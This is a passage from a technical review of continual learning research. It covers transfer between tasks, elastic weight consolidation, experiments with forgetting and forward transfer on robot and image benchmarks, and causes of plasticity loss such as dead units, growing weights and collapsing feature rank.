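The mixed-data runs also do not measure quite the same thing as the other experiments. The new adapter had never trained on the source task, so its gain came from having the old data available. Old data is not always enough, since the network in Thrun's experiment that trained on all the objects together gained very little.

### Choosing a source

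To test the third condition, Meng and colleagues trained on every ordered pair of the eight tasks, with 50 target examples. In 10 of the 56 pairs, the loss on the target was higher than it was without training on the source. Training on text from a summarisation task raised the loss on science questions by 0.27, and training on science questions raised the loss on an arithmetic task by 0.26. The largest reduction in loss, 0.88, was from one arithmetic task to the other. The reduction in the opposite direction was only 0.20.

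Measuring every pair takes too much compute when a source has to be chosen as soon as a task arrives. Meng and colleagues instead give each task a signature, its average gradient over ten batches at a shared initial adapter, and choose the source whose signature has the highest cosine similarity to the new task's. In the quadratic model, this similarity would equal $r$ exactly, because the gradient at zero is $-w^*$. The signature identified the best source for four of the eight targets, while random choice would have a one in seven chance for each target. The best alternative that did not use gradient directions identified the best source for two.

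A direct test supports the reasoning behind it. After one step on the target task, Meng and colleagues took a second step of fixed length on another batch and measured the change in the target's loss. The second step lowered the loss by 0.30 when the batch came from the best-aligned source, 0.12 when it came from a middling source, and 0.02 when it came from the worst. Another batch of target data lowered it by 1.08.

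Their training method, Transfer-Selective Replay, stores each task's signature, 100 of its examples and a copy of the adapter from the end of the task. Half of the training on a new task uses old examples, mostly from the tasks with the most similar signatures. The method also keeps the model's outputs close to those of the stored adapters, to limit forgetting. The table gives average accuracy right after training on each task, in two sequences of eight tasks with 50 examples each. One is the varied sequence described above, and the other consists entirely of numerical reasoning tasks.

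| Sequence and model size | No replay | Even replay | Transfer-Selective Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks, 0.5 billion weights | 39.8% | 42.7% | 43.9% |
| Varied tasks, 7 billion | 66.0% | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| Numerical tasks, 0.5 billion | 31.6% | 31.4% | 33.0% |
| Numerical tasks, 7 billion | 58.7% | 57.9% | 58.2% |

The lead over even replay is 0.3 to 1.6 points, while repeated runs of either method typically varied by 1 to 2 points. Some of the lead may also come from the stored adapters rather than the choice of examples. On the varied tasks with the smaller model, accuracy at the end of the sequence differed more, at 47.5% compared with 45.1% for even replay and 26.4% for no replay, but this measure also reflects forgetting.

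The choice of source matters only if some sources help more than others. On the numerical tasks, which all need similar skills, mixing in all the other tasks did better than choosing one, by 0.6 points with the smaller model and 1.5 with the larger. On six further pairs from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks, source data helped in five, and related sources helped barely more than unrelated ones. Even among the original eight tasks, the three that required generating text improved with every source. The third condition therefore applies mainly to varied classification tasks.

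Larger models also gain less from earlier tasks. With 7 billion weights, even the best source task chosen in hindsight added nothing on the varied tasks, because the model could get nearly everything it needed from 50 examples. On the numerical tasks there was still headroom, but the gain available from the other tasks fell from 3.3 points to 0.3. Headroom means that more target data would help, but the earlier tasks may not contain the missing information. Transfer could also exceed the headroom, since an earlier task might teach something that 500 target examples do not.

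## Whether remembering old tasks helps in learning new ones

Old data can help a model that has nothing to remember, as Meng and colleagues found when they mixed it into the training of new adapters. Whether a network learns new tasks better because it remembers old ones is a separate question, and researchers disagree about the answer. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Training on old tasks leaves something in the network that is useful for new tasks.
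2. Forgetting destroys it.
3. Preventing forgetting does not hinder new learning by more than it saves.

If all three premises are true, methods that forget less should transfer more. Much of the dispute is about the last premise, which is easy to overlook.

How much old tasks help depends on which tasks they are. Wołczyk and colleagues measured forward transfer for all 100 ordered pairs of ten robot tasks and found an average of 0.28, with few negative values. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, however, reported mostly negative transfer between similar robot tasks, and Meng and colleagues found that training on some language tasks made a model worse at others. A method that aims only to prevent forgetting may favour the wrong tasks for learning new ones. Meng and colleagues mention that one such method, InsCL, replays more data from dissimilar tasks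 because the network is more likely to forget them, whereas their own method replays mostly similar tasks.

### How elastic weight consolidation protects old tasks

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is one of the most frequently tested methods in this dispute. It keeps no old data. After each task it stores the weights and estimates how much the task depends on each of them. During the next task it adds a penalty to the loss for changing the important ones:

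$$\ell_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_k F_k\left(\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_k$ is weight number $k$, $\theta_k^{\text{old}}$ is its value at the end of the previous task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $F_k$ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

$$F_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^2\right]$$

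Here, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the network assigns to output $y$ for input $x$. The average is over inputs from the old task and outputs drawn from the network's own predictions. $F_k$ is large if a small change in the weight would change those predictions a lot.

When there are several old tasks, the version that Wołczyk and colleagues tested adds up their importances and penalises distance from the most recent weights. The sum never gets smaller. To see what this does, suppose the new task's loss depends on a single weight as $\frac{1}{2}a(\theta - \theta^*)^2$, and each of $n$ old tasks gave that weight importance $F$. Setting the derivative of the total to zero shows that the weight moves only a fraction of the way from its old value to the best new one:

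$$\frac{a}{a + 2\lambda n F}$$

If $2\lambda F = a$, the weight moves halfway after one old task, a tenth of the way after nine and a twentieth after 19. Protecting old tasks therefore restricts new learning more as the sequence gets longer, unless new tasks can use weights that the old ones do not need.

### Forgetting and transfer on robot tasks

Wołczyk and colleagues designed Continual World to measure transfer because they thought earlier benchmarks were better suited to measuring forgetting. A simulated robot arm learns ten tasks and then repeats them. The network receives 12 numbers that give the positions of the gripper, the goal and up to two objects, and it outputs four numbers that control the arm and gripper. Each task has its own final layer and gets a new one when it is repeated.

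The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains two networks. The actor chooses the robot's actions, and the critic estimates how much reward an action will bring. Most of the methods protected only the actor against forgetting, because the finished robot doesn't need the critic and protecting the critic made performance worse.

Three of the methods resemble EWC. L2 uses the same penalty but treats all weights as equally important, while memory-aware synapses (MAS) and variational continual learning (VCL) estimate importance in other ways. PackNet reserves 5% of the weights for each task and freezes them afterwards. Perfect Memory stores all earlier experience and mixes it into the new training. In the table, forgetting is the average drop in success rate between the end of training on a task and the end of the sequence.

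| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| VCL | 0.48 | 0.01 | −0.49 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

The four methods that penalise changes to weights forgot almost nothing, but learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh network. Ordinary training forgot almost everything but had the highest transfer. PackNet avoided this trade-off, since it forgot nothing and transferred about as much as ordinary training, but remembering the old tasks gave it no extra transfer. All the methods fell well short of 0.46, the average transfer the robot would reach if it learned each task directly after the most helpful earlier one.

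Perfect Memory's low forgetting is misleading because the robot succeeds at 12% of its tasks, so it has little to forget. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports the same problem in models that control robots from images and instructions. Models without pretraining sometimes forgot little because they had not learned the tasks. Pretrained models also forgot little, but they kept learning. The paper's evidence that they kept learning is a success rate that combines old and new tasks.

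The transfer scores also depend on the methods' training settings. On the first task there is nothing to transfer or protect, so every method should score about zero. Most scored around 0.13, but PackNet scored −0.49 and Perfect Memory 0.43, probably because PackNet limits its gradients to a very small size and Perfect Memory used batches four times as large as the others. PackNet may therefore carry over more from earlier tasks than its transfer score of 0.19 suggests. Wołczyk and colleagues also chose each method's settings for the best final success rate over all tasks. A weaker EWC penalty might have given more transfer but also more forgetting.

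The second pass through the ten tasks is a harder test of the argument. A network that still remembers a task should relearn it quickly, even with a new final layer. Instead, EWC's average transfer fell from about 0.02 in the first pass to −0.39 in the second. The accumulating penalty cannot be the whole reason, because transfer also fell under ordinary training, which has no penalty, from 0.32 to 0.08. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest loss of plasticity or poor exploration as causes.

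### Whether forgetting destroys what new tasks need

Wołczyk and colleagues tested the effect of forgetting directly by training robots on eight sequences of three tasks, A, B and C, chosen so that A helps with C much more than B does. If learning B erases what the robot learned from A, the benefit for C should disappear, and a method that protects that knowledge should preserve the benefit. The table gives forward transfer to C.

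| Tasks A, B and C | A then C | B then C | All three, ordinary training | All three, EWC | All three, PackNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window, press handle, pull out peg | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Hammer, close window, close tap | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Average of eight sequences | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

In four of the eight sequences, ordinary training kept nearly all of A's benefit despite the task in between. In the other four, it lost between 0.11 and 0.58. Forgetting therefore doesn't always destroy useful knowledge. On average, the two protective methods lost more of the benefit than ordinary training, which has no protection.

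A network can fail at an old task and still retain most of what it learned. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, trained image classifiers on sequences of 5 to 20 tasks. After each task they copied the network, gave the copy up to ten examples of some other task in the sequence, took ten gradient steps and measured its accuracy. Networks trained in the ordinary way were often close to chance on old tasks without any examples, but after five examples they were nearly as accurate as networks that had replayed old data throughout. The examples helped much more on old tasks than on tasks the network had never seen, so they must have revived earlier learning. French described this quick relearning in 1999. Because of it, a large drop in test accuracy is poor evidence that a network has lost useful features.

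In a follow-up study of the robot tasks, *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) carried over one part of the learner at a time from one task to the next. Keeping only the critic gave an average transfer of 0.20. Keeping only the actor gave 0.06, and using the old actor to collect the first data on the new task gave 0.09. Most of the transfer therefore came through the critic, which EWC and PackNet had left unprotected in the earlier experiments. Those experiments show that protecting the actor hinders learning on new tasks, but they provide less evidence about the value of remembering the critic.

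Protecting the critic is not a simple solution, because its old estimates can be wrong for the new task. When the researchers froze all but the final layer of the old critic, transfer fell to −1.29 and was negative for all 100 pairs. The old weights were a good starting point but had to remain trainable, as Rusu and colleagues had found with video games.

### Using old policies to explore

Some methods in the 2022 experiments also improved both memory and transfer. Behavioural cloning stores a sample of situations from each task with the actor's responses, and trains the actor to keep giving those responses to those situations while it learns later tasks. On the ten-task sequence, it reached a final success rate of 0.84 and a forward transfer of 0.41, compared with 0.10 and 0.31 for ordinary training.

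Cloning the actor made no difference to transfer when there were only two tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that over a longer sequence the learner accumulates knowledge and can draw on the most relevant old task. They also suggest that cloning may push the network towards more general features. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Another improvement used the remembered skills directly. Soft actor-critic normally starts each task by collecting data with random actions for 10,000 steps. The researchers instead tried all the old policies on the new task and collected the data with the most successful one. With EWC, this raised forward transfer from 0.03 to 0.25 on ten tasks and from −0.14 to 0.28 on twenty. The gain on twenty tasks comes partly from repetition, since the best old policy for a returning task may be the one the robot learned for it the first time. The ten-task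 sequence has no repetition, so the gain there shows that EWC had preserved useful skills that the standard training procedure made little use of.

Combining behavioural cloning with old-policy exploration gave a transfer of 0.54 on twenty tasks, close to the reference value of 0.55, which was recalculated to include the benefit of better exploration. On these tasks, then, a method can remember old tasks well and still have high transfer to new ones. The poor results from 2021 were partly due to how the methods protected and used their memory.

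### Chen and colleagues' reply

Chen and colleagues accept that many methods learn new tasks more slowly because they protect old ones, but do not think this slowdown should count against the knowledge those methods retain. They therefore use the few-shot probe on frozen features described earlier.

They trained ResNet50, a large image-recognition network, on six task sequences. In two of these, CLEAR10 and CLEAR100, the classes stay the same, but each task uses photographs from a later year, running from 2005 to 2014. Each of the other four splits a collection of photographs into tasks with different classes. Unlike Split CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 Superclasses has five tasks of 20 classes, and each task includes one class from each of 20 broad groups.

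The methods included ordinary training, A-GEM, replay from a small memory, and two that used all the data from earlier tasks. The first of those two, multitask training, added the old data to the new. The second, a version of the meta-learning method FOMAML, looked for weights from which a few training steps on one batch of a task also improve performance on other batches.

Chen and colleagues ranked all the runs twice, once by how well they retained old tasks and once by how well their features transferred, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The results below are for networks that started from random weights, with 20 examples per class for the transfer tests. The last column compares retention with a measure of feature diversity.

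| Task sequence | Retention and transfer, frozen features | Retention and transfer, whole copy trained | Retention and feature diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 Superclasses | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| CLEAR10 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| CLEAR100 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Split ImageNet | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Runs that forgot less had more useful features on every sequence, although the relation was weak on the superclasses. The correlation there was 0.30 with five examples per class, which could easily be chance. Pretrained networks showed the same overall pattern.

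Feature diversity was meant to explain why. For the features $\Psi$ of the next task's test images, with $\Psi^c$ for those of class $c$, the score is

$$\log\left|\alpha\Psi^\top\Psi + I\right| - \sum_c \log\left|\alpha_c\Psi^{c\top}\Psi^c + I\right|$$

where the bars denote a determinant and $\alpha$ and $\alpha_c$ adjust for the number of images. The first term grows as the features of all the images spread out in more directions, and the sum grows as images within a class do. A high score means that the classes are far apart and each class is compact, which makes a linear classifier's job easier.

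This explanation fits some sequences but not Split CIFAR-100, where retention and transfer were most closely related. The methods' average forgetting on that sequence ranged from about 3 to 26 percentage points, but their diversity scores were all between 224 and 226, with uncertainties of 2 to 5. Something other than diversity, as this score measures it, must explain the differences in transfer.

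### How much the correlations prove

Multitask training and FOMAML, the two methods that tended to forget least and transfer best, had access to every example from every earlier task. Their results show what a network can learn when it keeps all its data, which most continual learners cannot do. The extra data could also explain the correlation between retention and transfer, even if neither causes the other. Training on old images preserves old skills, and training on more varied images gives a network better general features, which help it learn new tasks.

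Chen and colleagues partly address this by varying the amount of stored data within a single method. Storing more examples for replay usually reduced forgetting and improved transfer. Differences between methods therefore can't be the only cause, but the extra data may have improved transfer directly, because a larger memory also provides more varied training images. Meng and colleagues' experiments with new adapters make this more plausible, because the data helped even when there was no old skill to preserve. They also found that keeping a model's outputs close to those of its earlier copies helped by steadying training, not by passing on knowledge from the copies.

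EWC is a better test because it protects old tasks without storing any data. Chen and colleagues tried it only on Split CIFAR-10, a sequence of five tasks, because larger experiments required too much computation. Compared with ordinary training, EWC reduced average forgetting from 32 points to 22 and raised probe accuracy with ten examples per class from 71.6% to 74.3%. Each accuracy is uncertain by about 2 points, so the result weakly supports the claim that memory by itself improves transfer.

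The correlations are also less certain than their significance tests imply. Each correlation pools five runs of a handful of methods, and runs of the same method tend to give similar results, so the runs are not fully independent.

Testing with frozen features cannot measure how well a network learns new features, so Chen and colleagues also trained the whole copy. The correlations remained similar on most sequences. But the training was short and used few examples. A network that adapts well to 100 images might still do poorly on a task that requires millions of training steps, so the result does not rule out a loss of plasticity that appears only in longer training.

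Chen and colleagues conclude that, for pretrained networks, retaining what was learned in pretraining matters as well as remembering earlier tasks. One method first trained only the new task's final layer and then the whole network, at a learning rate ten times lower than the other methods used. On Split CIFAR-100 it forgot roughly as much as FOMAML, but its features transferred better. It also kept more of its accuracy on ImageNet, the pretraining dataset. The conclusion is plausible, since ImageNet covers far more kinds of object than the later tasks, but Chen and colleagues brought in the ImageNet scores to explain an exception to their rule.

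### Longer sequences and different benchmarks

Inamdar and colleagues tested EWC on longer sequences with the same few-shot method they had used for old tasks. On five tasks of telling two digits apart, EWC adapted well to future tasks. On sequences of 20 tasks, its accuracy after ten examples fell steadily beyond the first few tasks, while ordinary training and replay improved slightly. The test copies probably started from a network that had learned little from recent tasks because of EWC's penalty. This agrees with the calculation above and with Chen and colleagues' small gain over five tasks.

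A-GEM's results varied with how much the tasks overlapped. It did well on a version of CIFAR-100 in which each task was a separate group of related classes, and poorly when related classes were scattered across ten tasks. Inamdar and colleagues attribute this to A-GEM keeping new learning separate from old, which does little harm if the tasks have little in common. But A-GEM corrects a step only when it conflicts with one average gradient, which is a fairly weak form of separation. The two sequences also differed in the number of tasks, the number of classes per task and the learning rate used for adaptation, so overlap may not be the only cause.

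EWC does better on the same study's second measure, which rescales each network's error so that its worst result in the few-shot test counts as 1 and its best as 0, then averages the error over the test. A low score means that most of the improvement came early. Suppose one network's error goes from 0.80 to 0.70 after five examples and stays there after ten, while another's goes from 0.80 to 0.60 and then 0.40. The rescaled errors are 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0.5, 0, which give scores of 0.25 and 0.50. The first network gets the better score, although it ends up 30 points less accurate. EWC was among the best methods by this measure on the 20-task sequence with overlapping classes, even though its accuracy after ten examples had declined there, because it improved quickly relative to its own limited range.

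*In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning*, an August 2026 paper that compares a model with two brain-like hemispheres to established methods, concludes that the benchmark affects forward transfer more than the method does. On clothing images, the methods' forgetting ranged from 0 to 79 points, but their gains in probe accuracy over an untrained network differed by at most 1.7 points. There was little room for larger differences because an untrained network's features already gave 84.5% accuracy, which limited the possible gain to 15.5 points, and every method gained at least 11.

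Split CIFAR-100 left much more room for improvement, and gains ranged from 34.2 points for EWC to 52.3 for the hemispheric model. Methods that forgot less generally transferred more, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across the seven methods, close to what Chen and colleagues found. But the hemispheric model and the second-best method had about 140 million weights, while the others had 11 million. The established methods also used layers pretrained on CIFAR-10, which may account for much of even the smallest gain. Among the smaller models, the one that forgot least gained 49.3 points, although it barely learned the new classes.

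The choice of task also affected transfer in Continual World. Average transfer varied three times as much across new tasks (standard deviation 0.21) as across old ones (0.07). Some new tasks benefited from almost any earlier task, while others benefited from very few.

### Disagreements about facts and about measures

Chen and colleagues' own results show that much of their dispute with Wołczyk and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. They also report accuracy right after training on each task, which reflects any harm that protecting old tasks does to learning the new one. On Split CIFAR-100, this accuracy was between 81.0% and 82.4% for all methods, despite large differences in forgetting and probe accuracy. On Split ImageNet, the probe results favour methods that forget less, but replay, which cut average forgetting from 55 points to 28, lowered accuracy right after training from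 72.2% to 69.7%.

Both findings can be true of the same networks. The probe is more useful to someone who will copy a network and adapt it freely, while accuracy during or after training matters more to someone who will keep using the protective method. EWC likewise has two different rankings in Inamdar and colleagues' study because one measure is based on accuracy and the other on when improvement occurs.

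Two studies disagree about how well ordinary training transfers to later tasks on Split CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues' high correlations imply that it transfers poorly, because it forgets the most. Inamdar and colleagues found it highly competitive on future tasks in the same kind of sequence, including when they trained a full copy of the model on a few examples. That test used ten gradient steps, and the learning rate for ordinary training was up to seven times as high as for some other methods. Chen and colleagues trained for 10 to 100 passes through the examples and chose the learning rate on validation data. They also tested only the next task, whereas Inamdar and colleagues averaged over all future tasks. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, and neither study varied them separately.

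## Loss of plasticity and its causes

A network can become worse at learning simply because it has already trained for a long time. This loss of plasticity may be one reason why Wołczyk and colleagues' robots gained less from earlier tasks on their second pass, even with ordinary training.

### Definition and common confusions

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, define the loss for a sequence of equally difficult tasks, each with the same number of updates $U$. They measure the average error at the end of task $K$:

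$$J_K = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_K}\left[\ell\big(f_{\theta_{UK}}(x),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $f_{\theta_{UK}}$ is the network after $UK$ updates, and $p_K$ is the distribution of the task's data. The network loses plasticity if $J_K$ rises as $K$ grows. The number of updates has to be fixed because a network that learns slowly might reach the same error with more updates.

Dohare and colleagues often use the average accuracy over all the training on a task instead of performance at the end of the task. Lewandowski and colleagues object that this average includes the errors just after a switch, so it could get worse even if the network still ended every task equally well. The average measures learning speed rather than final performance. Both measures compare a network with its own past, not with a fresh network.

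Forgetting differs from loss of plasticity because it concerns performance on old tasks. Zhu and Jin (2026) conflate the two in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*. They found that forgetting accompanied a collapse of the network's features into fewer dimensions, which they treat as a sign of lost plasticity. But accuracy on old tasks doesn't show whether a network has become worse at learning new ones.

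Negative transfer can come from a single misleading task. In the quadratic model, an unrelated old solution harms every task equally, whereas loss of plasticity builds up with training. Random pixel permutations help to separate the two effects because each new permutation is, on average, equally unlike the one before it, so a steady decline over hundreds of permutations cannot come from one misleading task.

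Old output units can also make a network appear to learn worse than it does. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, discusses a ten-task experiment by Chaudhry and others in which every task added new outputs. The old outputs competed with the new ones, so accuracy on a new task could be low even if the network had learned it well. When the experimenters removed the old outputs at the start of each task, most of the apparent loss of plasticity disappeared.

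A real decline can take two forms. A network may fail to fit the new training data within its training budget, or it may fit the data perfectly but generalise worse to new examples. The measure, as Lewandowski and colleagues use it, detects only the failure to fit. The best-known early result is about generalisation.

### Training on half the data first

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on a random half of an image collection until they converged, then on all of it. They compared these warm-started networks with fresh ones trained on all the images from the start. The table gives accuracy on held-out images. Adam is a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight.

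| Network and optimiser | CIFAR-10, fresh | CIFAR-10, warm start | CIFAR-100, fresh | CIFAR-100, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| ResNet, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| Fully connected, SGD | 39.0% | 37.4% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| Fully connected, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% | 11.6% | 9.9% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% | 16.9% | 16.3% |
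| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% | 10.2% | 9.9% |

The warm-started ResNets fitted the training images as well as the fresh ones did but generalised worse. Logistic regression was hardly affected. Like the quadratic model, it has a convex loss, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck.

The accuracies are low because Ash and Adams used a small, fixed learning rate and did not alter the images to create extra training data. When they tried other learning rates and batch sizes, some warm-started networks matched the accuracy of the fresh ones. But these networks took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had lost the head start from earlier training. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to lower a warm-started network's final accuracy.

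One possible cause is an imbalance in the gradients. A network that already fits the old images has small gradients on them and much larger ones on the new images, so the new half of the data dominates the early training steps. A fresh network learns from both halves at once.

Dohare and colleagues found a similar gap with better training techniques, including training on altered images, a learning-rate schedule and a penalty on large weights. They started training a network on five classes of CIFAR-100, then added five more at a time while keeping all the old images. With all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network retrained from scratch.

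### Online Permuted MNIST

Warm-starting involves only one change in the data. To test whether the damage accumulates over repeated changes, Dohare and colleagues built Online Permuted MNIST, a sequence of 800 permuted-digit tasks. The network trains on each task's 60,000 images once, updating its weights after every image. It uses the same ten outputs for every task, which rules out competition from outputs left over from earlier tasks, and it receives no signal when the task changes.

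Accuracy on a task is the share of its images that the network classifies correctly as they arrive. The network classifies each image before training on it, so it is always tested on an image it has not yet seen in that arrangement. Accuracy therefore reflects both how fast the network learns and how well it generalises.

The main network had three hidden layers of 2,000 units. Its accuracy rose over the early tasks and then fell steadily at a range of step sizes. A step size of 0.003 worked best. Dohare and colleagues also compared layers of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units over 150 tasks. The smallest networks declined most, but even the largest lost some plasticity.

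They then varied how often the permutation changed while keeping the total at 48 million images. The runs ranged from 4,800 tasks of 10,000 images each to 48 tasks of a million each. Accuracy fell across tasks even at the slowest rate, when the network saw each image about 17 times before the permutation changed. On a harder sequence of 2,000 tasks from ImageNet, accuracy dropped from 89% on an early task to 77%, about the level of a linear network.

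*Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) also found a consistent decline in test accuracy for a network of the same size trained on permuted digits with mini-batches and a version of Adam. However, a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, improved over successive tasks when it also replayed stored examples. The decline is therefore not inevitable in deep networks, but this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the Transformer's architecture from that of replay. *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (2026) adapts the permuted-digit test to compare networks that change size during training.

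*What are the real problems of continual learning?* mentions another objection, that plasticity loss is an artefact of hard boundaries between tasks and might not occur if the data drifted gradually. Dohare and colleagues have some evidence against this from a problem in which a network predicts a number from a string of bits. Every so often, one of the bits that define the current situation flips, while the rest stay fixed. They tried six activation functions, which turn a unit's input into its output, and the networks got worse over time with all of them. These networks had only five hidden units, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found plasticity loss in language models that trained on a constant mixture of languages. Plasticity loss can therefore occur without abrupt changes, though they may make it worse.

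### Units that stop responding

Dohare and colleagues examined what had changed inside the declining networks. The learning algorithm stayed the same from the first task to the last, so the difference had to be in the weights.

One change was that many units had stopped responding. Most of these networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. Such a unit computes

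$$h = \max(0, z) \qquad z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

and the gradients for its incoming weights $w_i$ and outgoing weights $u_k$ are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} \delta\, x_i & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases} \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_k} = e_k\, h$$

Here $\delta$ is the effect of the unit's output on the loss, and $e_k$ is the effect on the loss of the input to unit $k$ in the next layer. If $z$ is negative for every image, all these gradients are zero. The unit is then dead, meaning that it contributes nothing to the output and gradient descent cannot change its weights.

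At a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. This can impair learning disproportionately, because a weight between two hidden layers can change only if the units at both ends are live. If a quarter of the units in each layer are dead, only $0.75 \times 0.75 = 56\%$ of those weights can still change. With Adam, about 60% of units died early in training, and the loss of plasticity was catastrophic.

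Dohare and colleagues write that a dead unit in the first layer stays dead forever on this problem because pixel values are never negative. This is certain only if the unit has no positive weights. For example, a unit with weights of −1 and +1 for two pixels is dead if only the first pixel is ever lit in the current task, but it will respond again if the next permutation lights the second pixel.

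Dead units cannot explain every case of plasticity loss. Leaky ReLUs let a small fraction of a negative input through, so they never stop responding completely. Lewandowski and colleagues compared activation functions on 1,280 digit images whose labels they shuffled for every new task. Networks with ReLUs and with leaky ReLUs both learned the first few tasks well but later did worse than a network with no activation function, which can represent only linear functions.

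### Growing weights

The average size of the weights also rose steadily in Dohare and colleagues' networks. Under Adam, each update changes a weight by at most roughly the step size. With a step size of 0.001, one update can change a weight of 0.01 by about 10%, but a weight of 0.1 by only about 1%. A unit with large weights therefore takes longer to change what it responds to.

Large weights can also limit how big a step is safe. Suppose that a tiny network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and that the correct output for an input of 1 is also 1. The loss is

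$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$$

Both $a = b = 1$ and $a = 10,\ b = 0.1$ solve the task. At a solution, the largest curvature of the loss is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. Gradient descent overshoots and diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by this curvature, so the learning rate must stay below 1 in the first case and about 0.02 in the second.

A small learning rate would not matter if all directions were equally steep, but it slows progress in the shallow ones. Dohare and colleagues suggest that growing weights worsen the condition number, the ratio $\kappa$ of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. In a quadratic loss, if the learning rate is 1 divided by the steepest curvature, each step multiplies the remaining distance in the shallowest direction by

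$$1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

Halving that distance takes about 7 steps if $\kappa = 10$ and 693 if $\kappa = 1{,}000$. The quadratic model of transfer has $\kappa = 1$ on every task, so it never loses plasticity.

The best support for this explanation is that methods that kept the weights small also reduced the decline on permuted digits, though a penalty on large weights did not stop it completely. Adam is a clearer counterexample, since networks trained with it had weights about as large as those from ordinary training but lost far more plasticity. Lewandowski and colleagues also found that weight growth did not predict which activation functions would lead to a loss of plasticity.

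In their experiment, the updates to networks with leaky ReLUs became larger as learning got worse. This also counts against the simplest explanation, that the updates shrink until the network stops changing.

### Features that collapse into few dimensions

A hidden layer with 2,000 units may carry much less information than its size suggests if many of them respond in the same way. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank. They collected the layer's outputs for 2,000 images in a matrix $\Phi$ and computed its singular values $\sigma_k$, which give the amount of variation in each independent direction. With $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

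$$\text{erank}(\Phi) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

To see how a low rank slows learning, consider a step that changes only the final layer. If $h_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$ and $e_j$ is the error in the output for image $j$, the output for image $i$ changes by

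$$-\alpha \sum_j (h_i \cdot h_j)\, e_j$$

If two images have the same features, updating only the final layer changes their outputs by the same amount. When the new task requires different answers for them, the network cannot separate them until its earlier layers change.

In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, effective rank fell as networks lost plasticity, early and sharply with Adam. They caution that low rank is not a fault in itself, since a low-rank solution may be good for the current task and only a poor starting point for the next. Other results also weaken the link between rank and plasticity. Networks trained with Shrink and Perturb, which repeatedly shrinks the weights and adds noise, had a lower effective rank than networks trained the ordinary way but lost almost no plasticity. In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment, networks with tanh units lost rank without becoming worse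 at learning, and a leaky-ReLU network still lost plasticity when a penalty kept its rank high.

Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lost more plasticity on permuted digits than networks trained the ordinary way, although their dead units, weight size and effective rank were about the same. None of these three explanations accounts for that difference, so Dohare and colleagues conclude that there must be other causes.

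### Fewer directions of curvature

Lewandowski and colleagues propose that networks lose plasticity because the loss becomes flat in more and more directions. They measure this with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes its curvature. At the start of each task, they count how many of the Hessian's largest singular values are needed to reach 99% of the sum of all of them.

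The full Hessian is too expensive to compute for most networks, so they approximate it from the gradients $g_i$ of individual examples:

$$H \approx \sum_i g_i g_i^\top$$

With this approximation, a direction without curvature is at right angles to every example's gradient, so the first step on those examples cannot move the weights in that direction. If the gradients of 1,000 images lie in only three directions, the network can combine only those three corrections, however many different errors it has to fix. The number of directions with curvature therefore also measures how varied the gradients are. Unlike the rank of the features, it depends on all the layers and on the new task's labels.

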